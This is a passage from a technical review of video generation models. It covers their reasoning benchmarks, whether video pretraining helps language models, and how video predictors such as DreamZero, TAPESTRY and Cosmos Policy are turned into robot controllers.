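The trained Wan model also improved on seven benchmarks made by other groups, by widely varying amounts. Its score rose from 10.2 to 38.2 on V-ReasonBench, where Veo 3.1 scored 24.3, and from 62.8 to 66.2 on RISE-Video.

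The training transfers better to tasks that resemble the training puzzles. He et al. used VGI-Bench's realistic scenes to test three open models trained on VBVR, and grouped the tasks by how closely their structure matched those puzzles. Wan 2.2 gained 40.5 points on tasks with a close match, 17.1 with a partial match and 6.2 with none. Wan 2.1 gained 13.8 and 3.2 points on the first two groups and lost 3.6 on the last. Wan 2.2's score on tasks that depend on the order of events fell from 37.0 to 25.8.

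Some of the improvement probably comes from better control of the video rather than better reasoning. The VBVR paper reports that untrained models often fail because they change the background or the objects while trying to solve the puzzle. After training, Wan 2.2 left more of the scene unchanged, and its ordinary videos had less motion, falling from 0.53 to 0.41 on a standard measure. He et al. saw the same effect in a knot-untying task. The trained model was hardly any better at untying the knot, but its score for following the rules rose from 0.02 to 0.34.

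*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points to the same conclusion. It used reinforcement learning to train a five-billion-parameter video model on just three puzzles: mazes, connecting matching colours and pushing boxes. The model scored 60.2 out of 100 on VBVR's unfamiliar kinds of task, compared with 61.0 for the larger Wan model trained on 100 kinds. A model probably wouldn't learn as many ways of reasoning from three puzzles as from 100 kinds of task, but it could well learn to keep the scene still and do only what the prompt asks.

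This is still a gain, because a model that keeps changing the puzzle can't solve it. It also resembles instruction tuning, which often makes a language model's existing abilities easier to use. But if control is most of what these models learn, the gains should level off once they stop making unwanted changes to a scene, and further progress will depend on the base model.

Reinforcement learning improved a video model more than further training on correct solutions did. Xu and colleagues started with a five-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2, already trained on their puzzles, and gave it 50,000 more examples. Its score on unfamiliar kinds of puzzle rose from 0.300 to 0.328 when it learned from correct videos, and to 0.377 when it made its own attempts and a program scored them. When a multimodal language model scored the attempts instead, the video model reached 0.345. An accurate checker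 seems to matter for video as it does for mathematics and programming, but few video tasks other than generated puzzles have one.

### How close video models are to GPT-3

Veo 3 resembles GPT-3 most in the range of tasks it can do. Without task training, it could sharpen photographs, outline edges, edit scenes and solve some mazes, though usually less well than systems built for each task. Like GPT-3, it is also very sensitive to the wording of prompts. Across ten prompts with much the same meaning, its success rate on random patterns in the symmetry task ranged from 4% to 68%.

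Video generators resemble GPT-3 less in perception, even though they do best at it. GPT-3 needed only a prompt, whereas OpenAI's first GPT, released in 2018, needed training for each task. GenCeption's results also depend on task training. For depth estimation, video generators are therefore closer to the first GPT than to GPT-3. They learn a great deal in pretraining, but developers need labelled examples to make use of it.

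Video models are furthest from GPT-3 in learning from examples in the prompt. Wiedemer and colleagues tested this with puzzles in which one pair of pictures shows a change and the model has to apply the same change to a third picture. Veo 3 could do this when the change was in colour or size. When the change was a reflection or a rotation, it did worse than guessing among the three possible answers. Taking the most common answer from ten attempts lowered the score further, which means Veo 3 was repeating the same mistake. It turned or reflected the object, but often in the wrong direction. In a harder puzzle, where several coloured grids illustrated a rule, one video in twelve completed the last grid correctly.

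These results are from 2025, and newer generators have done better on other puzzles. But high scores on familiar puzzles are not evidence that a video model can learn a task from examples, which is the ability that let people use GPT-3 for things its developers had not thought of.

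## What video adds to language models

Language models can already learn a task from examples in a prompt, and developers can train one network on both text and video. This also tests how general the skills learned from video are. If predicting video teaches a model both to see and to reason, the model should get better at problems posed entirely in words.

### Text and video in one network

Tong and colleagues trained models from scratch on 520 billion text tokens, either alone or with another 520 billion tokens of multimodal data. The multimodal data was either raw video without captions, web images with captions, or a mixture of these two and video labelled with actions. They measured text prediction by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 13 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among 13 equally likely tokens.

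The model trained on both text and raw video predicted ordinary web text slightly better than the text-only model did, but predicted a less familiar collection of notes slightly worse. Captioned images harmed text prediction the most. Tong and colleagues attribute this to the captions, which differ from normal web text, rather than to the images. They found that captions rewritten by a model differed more from web text than the original captions did, and that training on them harmed text prediction more. Raw video, which has no captions, did the least harm, which fits their explanation.

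In the largest runs of one set of scaling experiments, adding visual data to the training text barely changed how well a model predicted web text. An ordinary network trained on both had a perplexity of 13.3, compared with 13.6 for one trained on text alone (lower is better). With mixture-of-experts networks, the one trained on both did slightly worse, at 12.3 compared with 12.0.

A model can learn to see without getting noticeably worse at language, but the results offer less encouragement that video will teach language skills. In the main comparison, the multimodal models trained on twice as many tokens as the text-only model but predicted text almost no better, whereas another 520 billion tokens of text would probably have helped. The models' design may have limited the gain. Text and visual tokens shared attention layers but passed through separate feed-forward layers, which hold much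 of a transformer's capacity. This separation reduces interference between the two kinds of data, but probably also limits how much training on one can help with the other.

Tong and colleagues trained models on every combination of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 billion tokens of text and of visual data. Adding text to a fixed amount of visual data consistently improved image prediction and made the generated images match their prompts better, but adding visual data to a fixed amount of text barely changed text prediction. They suggest text helped more partly because users prompt image generators in words, so a model that understands text better more often generates what the user asked for.

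Video was more useful for answering questions about images. One model trained on 100 billion tokens of such questions and answers. Others trained on 20 billion of those tokens plus 80 billion tokens of raw video, captioned images or plain text. All of them did better than the first model, even though it trained on five times as much data for the task. Since plain text also helped, the advantage seems to come from varied training data in general rather than from video in particular.

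### Real images against blank padding

An average over all text could hide an improvement in a few abilities, such as following directions. Wu and colleagues found some sign of this in their Tencent scaling study. Training on images and documents left the average over 16 text benchmarks about the same but improved answers to maze and map problems described only in words, with larger gains in larger models. But the images came with captions and articles, so the extra text might have caused the improvement.

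The group then designed a better test, described in *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They trained pairs of models on the same text in the same order. One model in each pair also received the images that accompanied the text, and the other received blank padding of the same length. The models had between 71 million and 3 billion active parameters.

The images made almost no difference to performance on ordinary language. Loss on plain text differed by at most about 0.13% between matched models, and average scores on 15 language benchmarks were close. On spatial problems posed in words, however, the largest model scored 44.3% with images and 39.9% with padding.

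Most of the benefit was in keeping track of where things are, following routes and planning moves. In Blocksworld, for example, a model has to list the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another, and a single illegal move means failure. The largest model solved 27.6% of these problems with images and 21.0% with padding. The benefit was much less consistent for geometry and physical common sense.

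This is the cleanest evidence that visual data can improve reasoning in words, but the effect is modest. Images added 4.4 points to the largest model's spatial score, while going from the smallest model to the largest added about 25 points even with padding. The benefit of images also varied irregularly with model size, from about 3.6 points at 128 million parameters to 1.2 at 874 million, and the researchers did not repeat the runs to measure the effect of chance.

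The experiment also provides little evidence about visual prediction. The images helped the models predict nearby words, but the training loss covered only the text, so the models never had to predict an image.

*Seeing to Generalize* (2026), a smaller experiment with artificial data, supports the same conclusion. Its models trained on pictures of coloured shapes and then returned to text. They averaged 69.5% accuracy on text problems with more items than usual, more than a text-only model did. The task is far simpler than ordinary reasoning, but the result shows that training on pictures can change how a model handles text.

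### Raw video after language training

Hwang and colleagues tested visual prediction itself, on a language model that had already finished its text pretraining. They started with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 1.7 billion parameters, and proceeded as follows:

1. They connected the model to SigLIP, an image encoder, through a small network that converts the encoder's output into the form the language model reads.
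2. They took one frame every five seconds from YouTube videos and made seven million clips of 16 frames, or 64.4 billion visual tokens in total.
3. They trained the model to predict each visual token from those before it. They used no captions and no loss on text.
4. They tuned the model on 3.9 million images with questions and answers, so that it could respond to users.
5. They gave a second copy of Qwen3-1.7B the same tuning without the video stage, as a control.

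The video stage improved the model's score on all four video benchmarks and all ten image benchmarks:

| | Original model | Tuned without video | Trained on video, then tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, average of 4 benchmarks | – | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| Images, average of 10 | – | 48.7 | 53.8 |
| Text, average of 14 | 51.4 | 48.0 | 48.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.4 | 49.9 | 54.8 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 45.6 | 28.0 | 29.2 |
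| BBH (multi-step reasoning) | 38.9 | 23.9 | 29.4 |

The gains on images and video are substantial for unlabeled training data, but they stopped growing after the first 30% of the video training.

The text result is much weaker. Both tuned models did far worse at mathematics than the original, because the tuning data contained only questions about images. The video stage seems to have preserved some of the model's existing skill rather than taught it anything new. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a model already trained on visual tokens has to change less during tuning.

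Even this protection may be due to chance. Two benchmarks, GSM8K and BBH, account for about 86% of the total gain on text, and two tuning runs from the same starting model differed by 11.7 points on BBH. That difference alone shifts the average across 14 benchmarks by 0.84 points, nearly the 0.86 points that the video stage appeared to add.

### Learning about time, or practice with images

Several details suggest that the model just got used to visual tokens rather than learning how events unfold. Each frame is a grid that the model reads row by row, so the next token is nearly always the neighbouring patch in the same frame. A clip of 16 frames has about 9,200 tokens, but only 15 of them are the first token of a new frame. Earlier frames can also help predict the other tokens, but the scene can change a lot in five seconds, which may limit how much they help.

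The gains also seem to reflect better reading of images more than better understanding of time. The largest were on questions about charts (8.2 points) and scanned documents (6.4 points). Scores on TempCompass, the video benchmark that tests fine details of timing, rose by only 1.5 points.

EgoSchema had the largest gain among the video benchmarks, at 4.8 points, but the benchmark may depend heavily on language. In *Cambrian-S*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave an image model written captions of the frames instead of the frames themselves. The model still beat guessing by more than 20 percentage points on EgoSchema and several other video benchmarks. A model can therefore score higher on such a benchmark without understanding movement better.

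Hwang and colleagues replaced the visual target with captions written by another model. Training to describe the current frame improved the average image score by less than 0.1 points, while training to describe the next frame improved it by 4.8, about as much as predicting visual tokens did. Both versions saw frames from the same videos, so seeing frames can't have been enough to produce the larger gain. Perhaps describing the next frame requires a model to extract more information from the current one. The small gain from describing the current frame is odd, since describing a picture ought to be good practice for answering questions about it, and the experiment needs repeating.

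If another copy of the model improved just as much when trained on the same frames in random order, the order of events would not explain the improvement. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that this test is needed but have not run it. The control also had no substitute for the video stage, which used about 20 times as many tokens as the tuning, so it is unclear whether spending the same amount of computation on unrelated photographs would have worked as well.

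### Pages of science as pictures

Visual prediction has improved verbal reasoning more clearly when the images show writing. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training models on the same scientific PDFs. One set of models trained on text extracted by software, about 80 billion tokens. The other set trained on images of the pages, about 20 billion visual tokens, and learned to predict the representation of each next image patch. Both sets also trained on the same ordinary text and then received the same tuning.

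The researchers compared training on page images with training on extracted text in four existing models, which they then tested on text-only questions. Training on page images gave better results every time. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Qwen 3 scored 77.1% after training on images and 74.9% after training on extracted text, while Llama 3.1 scored 47.1% and 43.9%. The advantage ranged from 0.6 to 4.8 points on mathematics competition problems. It was usually smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, and always less than one point.

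A model can evidently learn something useful for verbal reasoning by predicting pictures, which counts against the idea that pixels carry too little meaning for visual training to help with text. But the pictures were full of equations, diagrams and arguments that scientists had written, so the result fits Levine's view that models learn to reason from records of human thought. All four models could already read, and the extraction software lost or garbled some of the content in the text versions. The advantage was largest on examples rich in figures, equations and tables, and disappeared on those that were mostly text.

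Zhang and colleagues have shown that a picture of a page can be a better training example than its extracted text, which is useful for a developer with a library of PDFs. Their result gives no reason to expect the same benefit from footage of traffic or waves, and filmed lectures would be a more natural next step.

### Prediction errors as a guide to memory

Besides testing benchmarks, the Cambrian-S team trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to answer questions about video, and added a small network that predicts the representation of the next frame, one second ahead. When the prediction is badly wrong, something unexpected has probably happened, so the system keeps that frame in more detail. It compresses or discards the predictable frames.

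They tested this memory on long video tours of indoor spaces. An editor had inserted an out-of-place object, such as a teddy bear, at four points in each video, and the model had to list where the object appeared, in order. Without the memory, its accuracy fell from 38.3% on ten-minute videos to 6.0% on hour-long ones, and to zero on anything longer. With the memory, accuracy stayed fairly steady as the videos got longer. In a second task, counting objects across many rooms, the system treated a large prediction error as the start of a new room, counted the objects in each segment and added up the results.

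*Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (2025) casts doubt on both tests. It reports that an image encoder that processed each frame separately, with no language model and no long-term memory, could solve the first task almost perfectly. In the second task, repeating each video up to five times in a row left the number of different objects unchanged, but Cambrian-S's accuracy fell from 42% to zero. This is what one would expect from a method that starts a new count at every break and adds the counts together, because it cannot recognise a room it has already visited.

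Prediction errors may still offer a way to decide which parts of a long video to store without much computation. Yang and colleagues found them more useful for this than measuring how much one frame differs from the last. But deciding what to store is a limited task, and success at it doesn't show that learning to predict frames made the language model better at reasoning.

### A language model plans, a video model draws

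If reasoning comes mainly from text, a video generator could get it from a language model. DETAR, a system from November 2026, takes roughly this approach. According to *Semantic Delta Tokens for Autoregressive Video Generation*, its developers wanted to use the reasoning that Qwen3-VL-8B, a model of text and images, had learned from text. They trained this model to predict how a scene will change, using 32 codes for each third of a second. A separate diffusion model, the five-billion-parameter Wan2.2, turns the codes into video.

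If the first frame shows a ball at the top of a ramp, the language-trained model outputs codes for the ball rolling down, and the diffusion model fills in the ball's colour, the wood grain and the shadows. The language-trained model therefore doesn't have to use any of its capacity on these visual details.

DETAR greatly improved physical accuracy over Wan2.2 alone. On Physics-IQ Verified, the corrected version of the benchmark based on filmed experiments, DETAR scored 48.1, compared with 21.2 for Wan2.2, 26.5 for OpenAI's Sora 2, and 41.2 for PhiZero, the next best system in the comparison. DETAR was particularly good at timing movement correctly.

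The developers also tested how much uncaptioned video contributed. The full system was trained on 5.7 million uncaptioned clips, then on two million captioned ones. A version trained without the uncaptioned clips got the same score on Physics-IQ Verified and did slightly worse on two other physics benchmarks, scoring 3.02 instead of 3.10 on one and 8.37 instead of 8.66 on the other. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the additional training in predicting uncaptioned video.

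Much of DETAR's performance on physics may come from its codes rather than from the language model. The codes leave out most of how a scene looks, which removes much of the unpredictable detail that LeCun complains about. The main comparisons don't include a version with the same codes and a predictor of the same size that had no language training, so we can't tell how much of DETAR's performance on physics came from text.

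### Which way the abilities travel

Across these studies, language improves vision more often than vision improves language. Adding text made Tong and colleagues' models better at generating images. *TextTeacher* (2026) uses a frozen text encoder to guide the training of an image model, and reports that this improved the model more than guidance from another visual model did. The gains from adding vision to language are mostly confined to spatial problems and pictures of written pages.

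Levine's argument predicts this pattern. Spatial problems are the natural exception, because pictures show directly what text has to describe at length.

There are other explanations, however. The benchmarks favour transfer from text to vision, since prompts for images are written in text but questions about history don't require images. Tong and colleagues also sampled video at only one frame per second, and Hwang and colleagues at one frame every five seconds, so the models may have missed most of what they could have learned from video about cause and effect. Most of the controlled comparisons used models with three billion active parameters or fewer, so a benefit that appears only in larger models would not have shown up.

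The encoders also make the comparison less clear, because both Tong and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues used versions of SigLIP, which had already been trained on captions.

A stricter test of whether video can lead to general capability would take a large model trained only on video, using an encoder trained without captions, and then train it on text. If it needed much less text than an untrained model to become good at mathematics, video would have taught it something general. In the studies described here, the models learned language either before vision or at the same time. The closest test is Tong and colleagues' grid of data mixtures, where the smallest nonzero amount of text was 25 billion tokens. A model trained on so little text has the most to gain from another source of general knowledge, yet adding up to 100 billion visual tokens hardly changed how well it predicted text.

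## From video prediction to robot control

Robot control is a fairer test of what a model learns from video than a reasoning problem posed in words. Picking up a cup depends on where things are and how they move, which video shows directly. But a robot also needs motor commands, which ordinary video doesn't contain.

### The missing commands

A video of a cook lifting a pan shows the pan's path, but not the commands that would make a robot arm move it along that path. A typical arm needs a target angle for each of seven joints and a setting for its gripper, about 15 times a second. Only recordings made with robots contain these numbers. *Cosmos 3* (2026), Nvidia's report on a family of models for robots and vehicles, lists 350 hours of recordings in DROID, the public dataset that V-JEPA 2-AC learned from. By comparison, YouTube has well over 100 million hours of video.

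Many systems deal with the shortage by splitting the problem in two. Let h be what the robot has observed so far, c the instruction, o the future camera frames and a the commands:

p(o, a | h, c) = p(o | h, c) · p(a | h, o)

The first factor is video prediction, which forecasts how the scene will look as the robot carries out the instruction. The second is inverse dynamics, which infers the commands that lead from the earlier frames to the later ones. Ordinary video can teach a model much of the first factor, so only the second strictly needs recorded commands. Inverse dynamics is also usually easier, because the model can see the result. If the gripper is two centimetres further left in the next frame, the command was probably to move left. But frames don't reveal everything about a command, because a gripper can look the same whether it is holding an egg gently or about to crush it.

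OpenAI's Video PreTraining applied this idea to Minecraft in 2022. Contractors played for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. A network learned from these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it, then labelled about 70,000 hours of gameplay video from the web. A second network learned to play by imitating the labelled videos. This worked partly because everyone who plays Minecraft uses the same controls. Labelling a cooking video with robot commands is much harder because the cook and the robot have different bodies.

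### Four ways to turn video prediction into action

The most direct approach is to generate a video of the task and then infer the commands from its frames. UniPi (2023) pairs a text-to-video model with a separate inverse-dynamics network. If someone asks the robot to put a cup on a shelf, the first network generates a video of the robot doing it, and the second outputs commands that should reproduce what the video shows. *TAPESTRY* (Collins, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors from the two networks add up, and that generating every frame is slow.

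Generating video and commands together avoids having to pass output from one network to another. Nvidia's DreamZero does this with one network that removes noise from future frames and future commands at the same time, so each can influence the other.

An approach that needs less computation is to attach an action module to the video model's internal features. In mimic-video, from 2025, the video model only partly removes the noise from a future clip, and a separate module turns the video model's internal activity at that point into commands, so the robot doesn't have to wait for a finished video. However, the action module starts untrained, so according to Collins and colleagues it can use what the video model has learned only indirectly.

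The remaining approach is to search over possible actions inside a world model, as V-JEPA 2-AC does when it looks for a movement that leads to a goal image. Tong and colleagues did this for navigation with their model of text and images. They wrote each movement as ordinary text, giving the distance and angle as numbers, and trained the model to predict the next camera view. To plan a route, a search program tries 120 sequences of eight movements and refines the best ones, much as V-JEPA 2-AC's planner does. The search program proposes all the commands, so the model never has to output one, but it must make many predictions for each decision.

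### How DreamZero works

DreamZero is the most thoroughly tested system that generates video and robot commands together. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026, *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*) built it from Wan 2.1, an open 14-billion-parameter model that generates video from a starting image. They added small networks to read the robot's joint positions and to convert commands to and from the generator's format, then trained almost the whole model on frames and commands together with flow matching.

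On a two-armed robot, it works in chunks of 1.6 seconds:

1. The model reads the instruction, the joint positions and up to about six seconds of recent video.
2. It generates the next 1.6 seconds of video, along with 48 commands.
3. The robot carries out the commands while the model prepares the next chunk.
4. Real camera frames replace the generated ones in the model's memory.

The last step prevents the build-up of errors that affects most autoregressive video. A wrong prediction can still cause a wrong movement, but the next prediction starts from what really happened.

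Ye and colleagues recorded about 500 hours of the AgiBot G1, a two-armed wheeled robot, as people operated it remotely in 22 places, including homes, shops and restaurants. They wanted variety instead of many repetitions of a few tasks. The average recording lasts 4.4 minutes and contains about 42 small tasks. They also trained a separate DreamZero model on the DROID dataset for the Franka, a single robot arm.

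Their comparison used two vision-language-action models (VLAs): Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 and π0.5, a successor to Physical Intelligence's π0. One version of each VLA started from a model trained on images and text but no robot data. The other started from the developer's released model, which had been trained on thousands of hours of data from various robots. Both versions were then trained on the same 500 hours of data as DreamZero.

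All AgiBot tests took place in unfamiliar surroundings with unfamiliar objects. The score was average progress through the task, so a robot that reached for the right object and then dropped it earned some credit. On ten kinds of task that appeared in the training data, such as stacking bowls and folding shirts, DreamZero averaged 62.2% and the best VLA 27.4%. On ten that did not, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, DreamZero averaged 39.5% and the best VLA 16.3%. DreamZero did best at taking a hat off a mannequin (85.7%). The VLAs without earlier robot training scored less than 1% on the new tasks.

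Progress scores may overstate the VLAs' ability here, because these models often reached for an object and tried to grasp it whatever the instruction was. Ye and colleagues also counted completed tasks in their tests of the Franka arm. In two attempts at each of 20 kinds of task whose verbs are missing from DROID, DreamZero succeeded nine times out of 40 (22.5%), GR00T five (12.5%) and π0.5 three (7.5%). The order is consistent with the AgiBot results, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

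DreamZero's advantage was smaller after training on specific jobs. With 12 to 40 hours of extra recordings for each of three jobs, it packed fruit much better than the VLAs but did about as well as the best of them at folding shirts and clearing tables. Video pretraining therefore seems to help most when a robot has few examples of the task, as one would expect if the video model supplies knowledge that the robot data lacks.

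### Half an hour with a new robot

Ye and colleagues next moved the AgiBot version of DreamZero to YAM, another two-armed robot. They trained the model on about 30 minutes of what they call play data, made up of 55 recordings of 11 tasks. DreamZero could then follow instructions to pick up and place objects that were not in those recordings, including a pumpkin, a teddy bear and a paper bag.

Half an hour is very little data, but Ye and colleagues give examples of the result rather than a success rate, and all the tests were variations on picking up and placing objects. They also acknowledge that the two robots have similar grippers. Moving to a five-fingered hand would probably take much more data, because the model would have to learn how each of many more joints affects what the camera sees.

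Another experiment tested what DreamZero could learn from video without commands. Ye and colleagues filmed either YAM or a person performing nine of the ten new tasks, and used the clips to train only the video prediction. Average progress on the nine tasks rose from 38.3% to 55.4% with 20 minutes of robot video, and to 54.3% with 12 minutes of human video. The model could already control the AgiBot, so it needed only video of the task. This kind of transfer would make ordinary video useful for training robots, but the evidence is still limited. Standard errors were between 8 and 10 points, and the clips showed exactly the tasks in the test, so we can infer little about what unrelated human video would add.

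### Speed, and controllers that skip the video

Without optimisation, DreamZero takes 5.7 seconds to produce each 1.6-second chunk of movement, so the robot would spend most of its time waiting. Ye and colleagues cut the computing time to 0.15 seconds per chunk on two of Nvidia's GB200 data-centre chips. Much of the speedup came from splitting the work between chips, reusing earlier results and storing numbers less precisely.

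The last part of the speedup came from removing all the noise in one step instead of four. On its own, this change lowered progress at clearing a table from 83% to 52%. Ye and colleagues raised it to 74% by training the model to predict clean commands while the video was still mostly noise. The fastest version may therefore be somewhat less capable. They also say that VLAs can run more than 20 times a second on consumer graphics cards.

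Collins and colleagues avoid most of this computation by not generating video while the robot is working. They argue that the model's weights already hold what it has learned about motion, so a robot can use that knowledge without generating the frames. Their system, TAPESTRY, starts from CogVideoX-2B, a video generator with two billion parameters, and treats each command as one small patch of video, which adds only 1,280 parameters. During training, the model learns to predict video alone, video with commands, and commands alone. On the robot, it predicts only commands, in a single step. Predicting a chunk of 16 commands took 0.084 seconds on a consumer graphics card. A five-billion-parameter DreamZero took 3.7 seconds on the same card, even after the researchers had sped it up.

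Collins and colleagues also found that more denoising steps made the robot's movements jerkier, although more steps usually improve a video. They attribute the jerkiness to the fine detail that a video generator learns to add in the last steps, since the commands for a smooth movement contain very little of it. DreamZero's developers had noticed similar noise and smoothed it with a filter.

TAPESTRY's best evidence for video training is a test on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The models trained on commands for one group of tasks, but only on video for the four groups in the test. TAPESTRY completed 76% of the test tasks, compared with 70% for both DreamZero and Cosmos Policy, another controller built on a video generator. A version of TAPESTRY with no video pretraining completed 58%, while controllers that did not use the videos of the test tasks completed 2% at most.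 So most of the success came from videos of the tasks themselves, and general video pretraining added 18 percentage points.

On a real two-armed robot, TAPESTRY completed 10 of 15 attempts under unfamiliar conditions, such as placing a Lego brick on a boomerang when neither object had appeared in any robot recording. DreamZero completed four. A version of TAPESTRY trained without the large collection of robot, human and internet video completed none, which supports the use of varied video. The lead over DreamZero is weaker evidence. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't statistically significant, and they used the five-billion-parameter version of DreamZero. In Ye and colleagues' tests of easy tasks, a model of that size made 21% progress, compared with 50% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

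### Commands as frames of video

*Cosmos Policy* (2026), from Nvidia and Stanford, turns a two-billion-parameter video generator into a robot controller without changing the generator's design. It rescales the robot's commands, copies the numbers until they fill a block the size of one compressed frame, and inserts the block among the real frames. The generator removes noise from this block as if it were a picture. Other blocks hold the robot's joint positions and a value, an estimate of how likely the task is to succeed.

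The controller averaged 93.6 out of 100 on a real two-armed robot, the highest score in the comparison, after training on at most 45 demonstrations for each of three tasks and 80 for a fourth. π0.5 and another vision-language-action model trained on the same demonstrations, after earlier training on far more robot data than the controller. These two models had the most trouble opening a sealable bag, which requires a grasp accurate to millimetres.

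Video pretraining contributed more to these results on some tests than on others. Without it, the success rate on LIBERO fell by only 3.9 points, from 98.5%, so LIBERO in its usual form is not a good test of what video adds. When the real robot folded shirts, removing video pretraining lowered the score by 18.7 points and made the movements so jerky that the developers stopped testing for fear of damage.

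Cosmos Policy can also plan. It proposes several chunks of movement, predicts the camera view after each, estimates the value of each predicted view, and carries out the chunk with the highest estimate. At first these predictions were too optimistic. The model had trained only on successful demonstrations, so it might predict that the robot still held the bag's slider when the robot had let go. The developers then trained it on 648 recordings of robots attempting the tasks, including failures. Planning with the retrained model raised the average score on the two hardest tasks by 12.5 points, but each decision took about five seconds.

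Internet video probably has the same gap, because people mostly post videos of tasks that went well. A robot can drop things in ways that few people film, so it has to learn some of what it needs to know from its own mistakes.

### How much action data is enough

Several experiments suggest that a model trained on ordinary video needs few recorded actions to learn what actions do. When Tong and colleagues varied the share of robot navigation data in a training mixture of 200 billion tokens, accuracy levelled off once that share reached 1%. In a related experiment, adding 50 billion tokens of ordinary video to 50 billion of navigation data improved planned routes more than doubling the navigation data did.

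One per cent is a small share, but it still comes to two billion tokens, or nearly eight million frames at 256 tokens each, though some frames may be repeats. Navigation is also easier than handling objects, because a movement mainly shifts the camera's view and the robot is supposed to avoid touching anything.

Dreamer 4, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, gave a similar result in Minecraft. Its world model learned most of what the player's actions do from about 2,500 hours of play, using recorded actions for only about 100 of them. A version trained on all the recorded actions then practised inside the world model. It learned to obtain diamonds without playing the real game during training, though it rarely succeeded.

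In late 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues changed even less of the original model in *Most of the Way There*. They froze MiniMax H3, a video generator with 33 billion parameters, and added new parameters equal to 0.34% of the total. They trained these on about 65 hours of video with recorded commands from two kinds of robot. The resulting model, Dianjing, predicts the video that should follow from a given set of commands. It therefore simulates a robot but can't control one without a planner.

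Wang and colleagues tested it on WorldOracle, which compares predicted videos with what happened when a real robot carried out the same commands. On 47 validation episodes, each addition raised the average score, out of 100:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original video generator | 24.5 |
| Trained on robot video without commands | 38.7 |
| Commands added | 52.7 |
| Training concentrated on high noise levels | 61.2 |
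| End of each generated clip passed on to the next | 63.3 |

The gain from high noise levels fits the explanation offered for why the Rubik's Cube models got colours wrong, which was that lightly noised video already shows the outcome. Wang and colleagues moved more than half of the training signal to examples with at least 90% noise, where the network has to predict, for example, whether the gripper touches the towel.

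On the official test, Dianjing came first on four of five parts. DreamDojo, which had trained on nearly 45,000 hours of mostly human video, scored about 20 points lower on the main parts. But the models start from different video generators, so the result doesn't show that the human video was useless. The 0.34% figure measures how little of the network had to change, and the 65 hours are the better measure of how much robot data it took.

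Predicting the effect of a command takes less knowledge than choosing a good one, and controllers seem to benefit from more action data. *Cosmos 3* compares two versions of a controller, both pretrained on images, video and sound and finally trained on DROID. One version also had a mid-training stage between the two, in which a quarter of the mixture showed robots, vehicles, cameras and people's hands together with their recorded movements. This stage raised the success rate on 120 simulated tasks from 28.1% to 36.8%.

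In another simulated test, mid-training mainly sped up learning. After 500 training steps, the version with mid-training succeeded in 24.6% of attempts and the version without it succeeded in none, but after 2,000 steps the rates were 97.4% and 95.2%. Action data may therefore matter less when a robot has plenty of practice at a small set of tasks than when it has to do unfamiliar ones.

### Comparing world-action models with VLAs

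A VLA has learned about language and objects from captioned images, but it learns about physics only from robot actions, according to an argument that *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, relays from the developers of a world-action model. If that is right, a world-action model should do better when both have the same robot data. The main comparisons are:

| Test | World-action models | VLAs |
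|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, new tasks (progress) | DreamZero 39.5% | Best VLA 16.3% |
| Franka arm, new tasks (completed) | DreamZero 22.5% | GR00T N1.6 12.5%, π0.5 7.5% |
| RoboLab, simulated tasks (completed) | Cosmos 3 36.8%, DreamZero 25.7% | π0.5 28.0% |
| RoboArena, real tasks (rating) | Cosmos 3 1870, DreamZero 1732 | π0.5 1555 |
| LIBERO, simulated tasks (completed) | Cosmos Policy 98.5% | CogVLA 97.4% |

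Nvidia developed all the world-action models in the table, and most of the results come from its own tests. RoboArena is more independent because anyone with the right robot arm can run two controllers on a task, without knowing which is which, and report the better one. DreamZero's lead over π0.5 there is large relative to the reported uncertainty, and is based on 211 comparisons for DreamZero and 799 for π0.5. Cosmos 3's top rating is based on only 20 comparisons.

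DreamZero and π0.5 rank in opposite order on RoboArena and RoboLab. Both were trained on DROID, so the robot data from the final training stage can't explain the change. A model trained on real video may handle simulated images less well, or the two sets of tasks may test different skills. Either way, a ranking from one benchmark is weak evidence that one type of controller is better in general.

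The closest match in robot data is between DreamZero and the VLAs that had seen no other robot recordings, and DreamZero led by a wide margin. But those VLAs made almost no progress even on familiar tasks, and results from a VLA that has barely learned to grasp can't show how well VLAs work with enough data. Poor tuning by a rival probably doesn't explain GR00T's results, because some of its developers, including Johan Bjorck and Linxi Fan, also worked on DreamZero.

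Model size is a more serious difference. Ye and colleagues gave every model the same batch size and number of training steps, but each step takes more computation in a larger model. They therefore also built VLAs with 5 and 14 billion parameters, the same sizes as two versions of DreamZero. Neither VLA made any progress on easy tasks, while the DreamZero models made 21% and 50% progress, so size alone doesn't explain the gap on this data. The comparison still leaves out the computation used to train the original video generator, and a developer can skip that training only if someone else has released a generator.

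The Cosmos 3 results also weaken the contrast. Without its action mid-training, the controller completed 28.1% of the RoboLab tasks, almost the same as π0.5, so its lead over π0.5 came from the extra action data. Cosmos 3 also contains a model that understands images and text, and Nvidia froze that model's weights while pretraining the video generator. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026), another survey, describes prediction and action generation as gradually converging, and Cosmos 3 fits that description better than it fits either side of the contrast.

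On present evidence, a pretrained video model is at least as good a starting point for a robot as a pretrained model of images and text, and probably better for unfamiliar movements. A VLA is still the easier choice for a robot that must react quickly on cheap hardware. Neither is reliable yet. Even the Cosmos 3 controller failed at more than 60% of the RoboLab tasks, and at about three quarters of the complex ones.

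### When the predicted video is wrong

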